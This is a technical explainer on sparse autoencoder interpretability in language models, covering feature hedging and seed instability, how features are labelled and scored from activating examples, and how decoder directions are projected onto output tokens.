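A narrower dictionary has less absorption but more hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when two concepts are correlated and only one has its own feature, that feature's direction picks up part of the other concept.

In the simplest example, the SAE has one feature and the data has two concepts. Concept A is present on 25% of inputs, and concept B appears on a fifth of those and never without A. If the feature points along A, it reconstructs A perfectly but misses B, for an average squared error of 0.05 × 1 = 0.050. If it tilts about 13° towards B, the error rises from 0 to 0.053 on inputs with A alone and falls from 1 to 0.553 on inputs with both. The average drops to 0.2 × 0.053 + 0.05 × 0.553 ≈ 0.038, so training tilts the feature. In the trained SAE, the feature did include B, at about a quarter of A's weight. A stronger sparsity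 penalty doesn't help, because the tilt never makes the feature fire on more inputs. If B tends to appear when A is absent, the feature picks up a negative amount of B.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with an SAE given the same extra training without new features. The movement was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but it still exceeded the level expected from noise at 65,536, the widest they tried. In one case, they added a single feature, which came to fire on links to CSS style sheets. The old feature that lost most of this direction was for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

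Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but hedge more because their inner dictionaries are narrow. Giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss improved sparse probing compared with both standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, though a single weight cannot balance absorption and hedging for every feature.

| Fault | Result | Source of the pressure | Worse when the dictionary is |
|---|---|---|---|
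| Splitting | Several features share one concept | Closer fit or fewer active features | Wider or sparser |
| Absorption | A general feature has gaps | Fewer active features | Wider or sparser |
| Hedging | A feature's direction includes part of another concept | Lower reconstruction error | Narrower |

### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features in each pair of SAEs one to one to maximise the total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

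TopK SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features across random seeds, while SAEs with 131,072 features on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had convincing labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. A concept's absence from one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

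In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked which features fail to recur across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on a middle layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a decoder direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more to its own, and unstable if at most 5% did.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
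|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their labels more often described word fragments or punctuation. Turning off four times as many unstable features, to make up for their lower frequency, still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction less than turning off stable ones.

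Together, the unstable features occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and it was much the same part in every run, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 concepts had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but features for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe a crowded plane about equally well. This shows one way instability can arise, but some unstable features in GPT-2 may have other causes.

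Recurrence across seeds also separates trained models from random ones, which average interpretability scores often fail to do. On a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. But a stable feature can still be wrong, because absorption and hedging come from the loss. Two seeds may well produce features with the same gap from absorption or the same mixture from hedging.

### Whether more data helps

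In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features fell as training increased from 10 million tokens, but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion. The share of stable features kept rising, but more and more slowly.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. The experiment measures agreement between SAEs trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't show how well two 500-million-token runs with different seeds would agree.

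*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) reports a more extreme gap in short training runs, where reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give. A flat loss curve therefore does not mean that the features have settled.

### No canonical set of units

Many researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would produce a list of a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into simpler ones). The features' dependence on the random seed is evidence against uniqueness, and they tested for completeness and atomicity.

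"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether SAEs are complete by moving features between SAEs of different widths trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half as wide, including one for "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information and not merely described it more coarsely.

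"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first, which had 49,152 features. The second SAE described the "Albert Einstein" feature as a combination of scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given the labels of such components, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time. However, the components explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The other 45% could include something specific to Einstein, so the result is stronger evidence that these features share parts than that they consist only of those parts.

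Leask and colleagues concluded that there is no single correct width, and recommended trying several for each task.

### The case for stable atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that much of this variation is to be expected even if a true list of features exists. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$ atoms. If the atoms occur in enough combinations, no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than $K$ active features per vector, and any exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ features needs at least $2K$ active features for some vectors.

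Real SAEs are smaller than $M$ and only approximate. For these, Peng and colleagues proved that a good dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where $p_i$ is how often the atom is active, the atoms are numbered from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. It shrinks as $m$ grows, so larger dictionaries recover more of the list, starting with the most common atoms. The guarantee covers only a small share of a large dictionary, though simulations recovered far more. It also requires the right sparsity.

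Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. The SAEs were trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search.

- **Many features of a small dictionary persist in all larger ones.** About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a match in every one of the five larger sizes.
- **Dictionaries trained on different data share features.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
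- **Large enough dictionaries contain both general and specific features.** For word prefixes, places and biological species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes.

The third prediction means that splitting should reverse. In one series, a dictionary with 512 features had a feature for the prefix "a" that fired on at least 88% of inputs beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the "a" feature fired on only 24% of the "ab" inputs, because "ab" now had its own feature. With 131,072 features, the "a" feature fired on at least 93% of inputs for each of the four prefixes, and each prefix also had its own feature.

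### How both could be right

The two sets of results partly measure different things. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or roughly 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. Those features could persist at every dictionary size even if most of the largest dictionary changed with the seed. In both sets of results, common features also tend to be more stable, so dictionaries plausibly contain a reproducible core of common concepts and many rarer features that are less reliable.

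Sparsity is probably the main point of dispute. Leask and colleagues' SAEs all had about 35 to 44 active features, whatever their width, while Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. When they used 128 for the smaller dictionaries too, the gap in the "a" feature disappeared. This fits the explanation for absorption, since an SAE that can activate more features than it needs gains little by merging two concepts. On language models, however, allowing more active features made the learned features less consistent across seeds. In GPT-2, the share of TopK features that were stable across seeds fell from 62% with 32 active to 50% with 80. More active features may therefore close gaps in general features while giving the SAE more freedom in how it describes the rest.

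The theory also assumes that a specific concept can be more strongly active than the general one it belongs to. Full absorption would then need a negative activation to correct the sum, which SAEs don't allow. In the "short" example both concepts always have strength 1, so absorption works perfectly. Nobody has established which assumption better fits the residual stream, where each vector describes a token in context rather than a whole text. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream a natural next test. Until someone runs that test, their results are a good reason to try larger dictionaries with more active features, but not a good reason to treat the features of an existing SAE as indivisible.

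### Checks before relying on a feature

1. Train a second SAE with a different seed, and more if possible. Report whether each feature behind the conclusion has a match, using both decoder directions and activations on the same text. Comparing SAEs within the original Gemma Scope doesn't test this, because Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that all of them started from the same seed.
2. Look for the feature at several widths and values of L0. A narrower dictionary may have a general version without gaps, and a wider one may show which concepts a feature was mixing.
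3. If the concept can be labelled, train a probe and read the cases that the probe catches and the feature misses. This matters most for monitoring, where a gap could hide exactly the cases of interest.
4. Group features that share a concept, such as those for "l" and "L", and measure or intervene on them together. The same grouping makes attribution graphs easier to compare.
5. If a feature doesn't recur, check whether the other SAE's features span the same directions jointly. If they do, base the claim on the group.

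Researchers who need one reproducible dictionary can pool several. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features from separately seeded SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to recur and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE of the same size, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

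## Labelling features from the examples that activate them most

Training gives each feature an index, an encoder direction and a decoder direction, but no label. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, called its maximum-activating examples, and write a label that fits them. The usual mistake is to write a label that fits these examples but few of the other passages that activate the feature.

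### From a body of text to a label

1. Run the model and the dictionary over a large body of text and store each feature's activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens in passages of 256.
2. For each feature, keep the top passages and also sample weaker ones. A common method sorts the feature's activations by strength into ten equal groups and draws from each.
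3. Collect near misses, which are passages that resemble the examples but leave the feature off.
4. Write a label. Paulo and colleagues gave a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with markers around the active tokens and their strengths listed after each passage.
5. Give the label alone to another person or language model, and ask where the feature will fire in unseen text.

Having a language model do steps 4 and 5 is called automated interpretation. In 2024, writing labels for a million features this way cost about $200. The 32-token passages keep the cost down, but a feature that depends on something several paragraphs earlier will probably get a poor label.

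### A label that fits every top example

Suppose a feature fires on "stop" after any negative contraction, such as "don't", "won't" or "can't", and most strongly after "don't". (EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses a similar example.) The feature fires in 1,000 of a million unseen passages, and 140 of those 1,000 contain "don't stop". The top twenty examples all contain "don't stop", so a researcher labels the feature as "stop" after "don't".

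This label matches 150 of the million passages, and the feature fires in 140 of them. Its precision, the share of matching passages in which the feature fires, is 140/150 ≈ 93%. Its recall, the share of passages activating the feature that the label matches, is only 140/1,000 = 14%, even though the label fits every top example.

| Label | Matching passages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
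| "stop" after "don't" | 150 | 93% | 14% |
| "stop" | 5,000 | 20% | 100% |
| "stop" after any negative contraction | 1,050 | 95% | 100% |

Paulo and colleagues found that labels written for real features from their top examples were concise and good at ruling out passages where the feature was inactive, but became much less accurate as activations got weaker. Labels written from examples across the whole range of activations covered more of the passages that activated the feature, though some were too vague to be useful.

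Some weak firing is probably noise. "Arabic script" is still a good label for the Arabic feature in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, even though the feature was less selective when weakly active. But weak activations also contribute to the reconstruction, so a label for the strongest activations describes only part of what a feature does. Reporting recall separately for strong and weak activations lets readers judge how much this matters.

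### The interpretability illusion

The top examples also depend on which text the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older Google language model, and found the sentences that most activated one neuron in its last layer. In text from the website Quora, these were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text they described historical events and began with a date, and in novels they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who searched only one of these sources would have labelled the neuron confidently, but the label would not have fit the top sentences from the other two.

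The same thing happened with other neurons, which averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the activation space looked as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% of lists of randomly chosen sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced much of the illusion to the geometry of the model's activations. The model gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to one another and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic.

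This experiment used whole-sentence vectors and no SAEs. An SAE feature is off on most text, which should make accidental patterns less common, but its top examples still depend on what the dataset contains. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features never fired on 10 million tokens from one web collection, compared with only 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. They also found that the choice of dataset made little difference to average label scores, though individual labels could still have changed. It is safest to collect examples both from text like the SAE's training data and from the text under study, and to compare the two lists before writing a label.

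### Three labels for one feature

Neuronpedia lists three automated labels for feature 51801 of an SAE on layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled it "Scientific research", GPT-4o-mini labelled it "specific scientific and technical terminology related to neuroscience and muscle function", and o4-mini described it as responding to parts of neural networks or of the nervous system. The labels from the two OpenAI models come from the same labelling method.

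All three labels could fit a few sentences from a neuroscience paper, but they make different predictions about other text:

| Test passage | "Scientific research" | Neuroscience and muscles | Neural networks and neuroanatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experiment on soil chemistry | On | Off | Off |
| How muscle fibres contract | On | On | Off |
| Training an artificial neural network | On | Off | On |

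No two columns are the same, so running the model on these three passages would rule out every label, or every label but one. Reading more top examples might not show which label is right. The feature fires on 0.232% of tokens, or about 23,000 times in 10 million, and twenty top examples are less than 0.1% of those firings.

### The mislabelled addition features

Addition is one of the few tasks where researchers can check a feature's label against every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. They found that they had made many mistakes when labelling these features from dataset examples alone, even though the examples ranged from the strongest activation down to zero.

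One feature, for example, was first taken to mean that the sum ends in 5, because of what came next in the examples. It actually fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59 = 95, but only the wrong one predicts that the feature will fire on 32 + 43 = 75. In the model's calculation, features for pairs of final digits feed into features for the final digit of the sum, so the wrong label makes an intermediate step look like the answer.

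In other cases, Ameisen and colleagues could not tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or those numbers were just common in the dataset. Ordinary language has no equivalent of the 10,000 sums, and they expected distinctions such as those between dozens of features for refusing requests to be much harder to draw. They also tried automated labels as a starting point, but generally found human labels more reliable.

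### Scoring labels automatically

Language models commonly score labels in three ways. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues estimated the costs below for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Score | What the language model does with the label | What it rewards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token; the score is the correlation with the real activations | Finding the right tokens and strengths | $3,600 |
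| Detection | Picks out the passages that activate the feature | Describing the right kind of context | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Sees passages with some tokens marked, and picks those where the marks are on the active tokens | Naming the right tokens | $676 |

The simulation figure assumes access to the language model's token probabilities. Without them, simulation costs about $18,700.

A label can do well on one score and badly on another. A label that names the right token but ignores the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Detection won't reveal when a label describes the context but omits the token. Human ratings of 81 labels had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

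More recent evidence on fuzzing is much less favourable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means a feature's score under one version of the procedure gives almost no information about its score under another. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M, then Apertus-8B.

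| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Dataset | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Language model writing the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Fuzzing scores changed a lot when only the label's wording changed, which suggests that they depend on more than its meaning. EleutherAI had noticed a related problem in 2024, when its scoring model failed to recognise passages with the wrong tokens marked. Detection was the most stable score overall, but it still varied considerably depending on which passages were randomly drawn.

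Some of the variation between datasets may be genuine, since a feature for legal language should behave differently on computer code. That can't explain why scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. Much of this variation was not visible in averages over all features. Detection scores on Pythia averaged between 0.655 and 0.688 on each of four datasets, yet the ten best-scoring features from one random draw overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict. A researcher who picks features by score should therefore average each feature's score over several draws.

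van der Ben and colleagues also found that these choices together affected scores more than the type of SAE did, so label scores from different papers are hard to compare. An average score is also weak evidence that a dictionary is good, since Korznikov and colleagues got similar averages from partly random ones.

### Passages that could prove a label wrong

The overly broad label "stop" shows a weakness that repeated draws cannot fix. Suppose a detection test uses 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random ones that don't. Only about 0.4% of passages that don't activate the feature contain "stop", so the random set will usually contain none. The label "stop" then scores nearly 100%, the same as the correct label. If the random passages are replaced with ones that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature, the broad label gets all of them wrong and its accuracy falls to 50%,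 while the correct label still scores 99%.

Several projects have looked for such hard negatives systematically. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, searched for sentences close in meaning to those that activate a feature and showed that existing labels were often too broad. Their method revises a label repeatedly and can split it into components when a feature responds to several things.

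*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied similar tests to features that seemed to represent reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't, but certain words and phrases are also more common in text that contains reasoning. A feature that tracks only those words and phrases would pass the comparison. The paper therefore tested whether inserting tokens into other text was enough to activate the features, and used a language model to write counterexamples.

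Agents can run the whole cycle of testing and revision. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one language model proposes four labels from the top examples, and others write test sentences, measure whether the feature fires, and accept, reject or refine each label. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature in a transcoder for Qwen3-4B as negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't".

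Han and colleagues compared the two sets of labels on ten features at each of four layers in each of three models. Averaged over the twelve layers, the score for writing new text that activates the feature rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.59 with the agent's. The score for predicting activations on existing text rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The first score can favour narrow labels, because a language model told only about "don't stop" can write ten sentences that all activate the feature in the earlier example. The agent also practises writing such text during its search, so the gain in the second score is probably a better guide to how much the labels improved.

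An agent can also test a feature on single words. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that inserts every token in the vocabulary into short templates such as "The ...". This can reveal tokens that activate the feature but appear in no stored passage. The agent writes a separate description of the feature's effect on the output.

Sometimes a feature with a reasonable label fails to activate on many texts that fit it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model a feature's activating examples without any label, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. These failures came from the features rather than from poorly matched texts. In a blind test, people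 judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it.

The share of features with this problem may not be 6% across the whole dictionary, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude most features, including rare ones and those that need a long context. Absorption is one known cause of such gaps.

### One label for many features

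A label can also be accurate and still fail to identify a feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features, although the experts' notes show that some of these were more specific, with one active in algebra and another in several languages.

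These figures probably overstate the problem for a whole dictionary, since many of the features concern singular and plural forms. Two features at different layers may also correctly share a label if the model carries the same information through both layers. Even so, saying that "the model uses its plural-noun feature" doesn't identify which of the 101 features is involved.

Detection cannot reveal this, because it tests each feature separately. If two features fire on the same test passages and have the same label, they get the same score. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature $f$ with the $k$ features that fire on the most similar text:

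$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big).$$

Here $g$ is one of the similar features, $t^+$ is a passage that activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ is one that activates $g$ but not $f$. A language model gives each passage a score $J$ for how well it fits the label of $f$. If the label fits both features equally well, the result is about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, this takes 32 comparisons. McCann did not test the score on real features, so nobody yet knows how many existing labels would pass.

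*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests whether features with very different decoder directions get similar labels. On 2,000 features from Llama-3.1-8B, the labels from its trained labelling model distinguished unrelated features better than Neuronpedia's labels, which tended to be broader.

### Grading the evidence for a label

The table applies the three grades of evidence from Lamsiyah and colleagues to the label of the "can't" feature.

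| Grade | Evidence | For the "can't" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The label fits selected activating examples | The top passages all contain "can't" |
| Moderate | The label predicts activation on unseen passages, both where the feature fires and where it doesn't | It predicts which of 200 new passages activate the feature |
| Stronger | The label survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones | The feature stays off on "won't" and "don't", and the label separates it from any other feature that fires on "can't" |

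Weak evidence for a label is enough when searching a large dictionary for candidate features. If a conclusion depends on only a handful of features, it is practical to test each label against the strongest grade of evidence, and researchers should publish the counterexamples along with the labels.

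## Projecting decoder directions to see what a feature writes

A feature's activating examples show when it turns on, but not how it changes the output. Researchers can estimate a feature's effects by comparing its decoder direction with the directions that later parts of the model read. The simplest comparison, with the unembedding matrix, produces a list of tokens.

### From a decoder direction to a list of tokens

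The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. Multiplying the matrix by a decoder direction gives every token a score:

$$(W_U d_i)_t = u_t \cdot d_i.$$

The feature directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. The calculation requires no text. A stronger activation multiplies every score by the same factor, so the order of the tokens stays the same. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this projection, known as the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020) to see what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer.

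Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied this projection to features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Some features promoted a recognisable set of tokens, such as verbs ending in "-ing", and others mainly suppressed such a set. A third kind split the vocabulary roughly in half, for example by whether a token begins with a space. The top ten tokens summarise this third kind poorly, and they can also make a feature look narrower than it is. One feature's top tokens were all pairs of capital letters, but the full distribution of scores showed that it promoted tokens in capitals generally.

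*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) tries to make the scores easier to read by training an SAE on the rows of $W_U$. A token's score then becomes a sum of contributions from a few learned directions, plus an error term.

### Direct logit attribution on one prompt

On a particular prompt, researchers usually want to know how much a feature favoured one token, A, over another, B. Direct logit attribution estimates this as

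$$\frac{z_i\; d_i \cdot (u_A - u_B)}{s},$$

where $s$ is the number by which the model's final normalisation divides the residual stream. (Some models also subtract the mean or rescale each coordinate at this point, and researchers can fold those steps into the unembedding vectors.)

Suppose the sadness feature has an activation of 5, its decoder direction has a dot product of 0.8 with the difference between the vectors for "sad" and "happy", and $s$ is 4. The feature then adds 5 × 0.8 / 4 = 1.0 to the logit difference, which multiplies the odds of "sad" over "happy" by $e \approx 2.7$. An activation of 10 would add 2.0 and multiply the odds by about 7.4. The formula uses a difference because adding the same amount to both logits leaves these odds unchanged.

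The attribution formula for John's sentence, $z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$, used a gradient $g$ that passes back through the later layers. Direct logit attribution omits those layers and holds $s$ fixed, so $g$ becomes $(u_A - u_B)/s$. This leaves out very little at the last layer but can leave out most of a feature's effect at earlier layers.

### Where the tokens mislead

Normalisation causes the mildest problem. The value of $s$ depends on the whole activation vector, so the same feature at the same strength would contribute only 0.5 logits on a prompt where $s$ is 8. Removing a feature also changes $s$, which slightly rescales every other contribution. Some token lists come from normalising the decoder direction by itself, but the model normalises the sum of everything in the stream.

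Suppression is easier to overlook. If a feature lowers the logit for "happy" by 1 and leaves "sad" unchanged, it favours "sad" over "happy" by 1 logit, yet "sad" won't be among its top tokens. "Happy" should appear at the bottom of the list, but Bloom and Lin found that the most suppressed tokens often made no sense as a group.

The most serious problem is that later layers also read what the feature writes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions from the intermediate layers of some models, and that models may represent the same feature differently at different depths. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, separated the direct and indirect effects. For a feature at layer $\ell$, a small increase in activation changes the logits $y$, before the final normalisation, by

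$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i} = W_U \Big[\prod_{k>\ell} (I + J^k)\Big] d_i,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J^k$ describes how the output of each later attention or MLP block responds to a small change in its input. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for the direct path, $W_U d_i$, and one for every route through later blocks. The logit lens keeps only the first term, while Query Lens keeps them all.

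Lee and colleagues compared the two methods by forcing features on after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They took the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking and counted how many appeared in each method's top 25.

| Model | Logit lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% |

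Even on GPT-2, the logit lens found only about 3 of the 25 tokens. The test may be too harsh, because it counts an obscure token as strongly promoted if it climbs from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, even though the model would still almost never produce it. Query Lens had its largest relative advantage in early layers, as expected. But $J^k$ depends on the prompt, so Query Lens doesn't give one fixed list of tokens.

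For some features, no fixed list of tokens can correctly describe what they write. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed each feature they studied in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features had a consistent effect in any of the three types of SAE they tested on Gemma-2-2B. Features involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt, or applying a rule stated there, mostly had widely scattered effects, which makes sense because the correct output depends on the prompt. These features still mattered for accuracy. In one task, where the prompt assigned labels to sets of words, removing nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were about equally active left it at 93.6% on average. Features for facts such as a city's country had less scattered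 effects, but these usually varied along several directions.

### What the weights show about a whole dictionary

Because these projections need no text, researchers can apply them to every feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used four of them to describe SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1:

| Projection | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Encoder direction onto the token embeddings | Which input tokens turn the feature on |
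| Decoder direction onto the unembedding | Which output tokens it promotes |
| Decoder direction onto the next layer's attention queries | What its token looks for in other tokens |
| Decoder direction onto the next layer's attention keys | How strongly its token attracts attention from later ones |

Liu and Deng called a token list coherent if its top tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about 24% of features per layer in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B had coherent output lists. These percentages depend on the cut-offs for coherence. Across the cut-offs they tried, the figure for Gemma-2-9B ranged from 10% to 51%, though the pattern across layers stayed much the same.

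In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers had coherent output lists, compared with more than half in the last. The encoder projection gave many coherent lists in the first layers and almost none after the first third of the model. Gemma 2 had coherent output lists at both ends of the model. It uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a coherent output list in an early layer may partly reflect the tokens that the feature recognises.

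Removing a feature with a coherent list changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing a comparison feature without one changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13. This supports the lists, but the comparison favours them because it measured both effects on the first feature's own top token, using the prompt where that feature was most active. The two features had decoder directions of similar length, but their activations may have differed.

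The attention projections identify effects that no token list can show. When Liu and Deng removed features these projections had selected, the targeted attention pattern changed far more than when they removed comparison features. The median ratio was at least 43 for features that affect queries and 9 for those that affect keys. A feature with a meaningless token list may therefore be directing attention.

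### Labels that include the output

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to label a feature from information about its outputs. One method gave the model the tokens from the unembedding projection. Another forced the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and gave the model the tokens whose logits changed most, so it also captured effects through later layers.

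In one example, a feature fired on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promoted words about war. We need both descriptions to infer that the feature probably helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label by giving it to a language model with three sets of texts and asking which set was generated with the feature turned up. Labels based on a feature's output generally did better on this test than labels based on activating examples, but worse at predicting which inputs turn the feature on. Combining both kinds of information usually gave the best results, with gains of 6–10% on both tests for Gemma 2.

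They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41% of the features and described complementary aspects for 23%. For another 23% the output label was more general, and for 13% there was no clear relation. This sample included only features whose labels had passed both tests, so it probably understates how often the two disagree across a whole dictionary.

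Output tokens can also help find text that activates a supposedly dead feature. Prompts built from the token lists and output-based labels activated 62% of the residual-stream features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, but only 9% of those on MLP outputs. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token, so these features may still have no role in ordinary text.

### Virtual weights and interference

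A feature that acts through later layers may have a meaningless token list but a clear effect on later features. For transcoders, the virtual weight $V_{ij} = d_i \cdot w_j$ is the fixed strength of the direct connection from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$. In a CLT, $d_i$ is the sum of the decoder directions that feature $i$ writes between the two layers.

Many of a feature's largest virtual weights are accidental, which makes them an unreliable guide to what the feature does next. Two random directions usually overlap very little, but among a million of them in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Two features can therefore have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights from a feature that promotes the names of games led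 to features with no clear connection to games.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) confirmed in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that such interference exists in a trained transformer. In a one-layer model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight makes the model's predictions worse whenever it has an effect. It connects an input token directly to an output token, so a badly trained dictionary can't be the cause of the interference.

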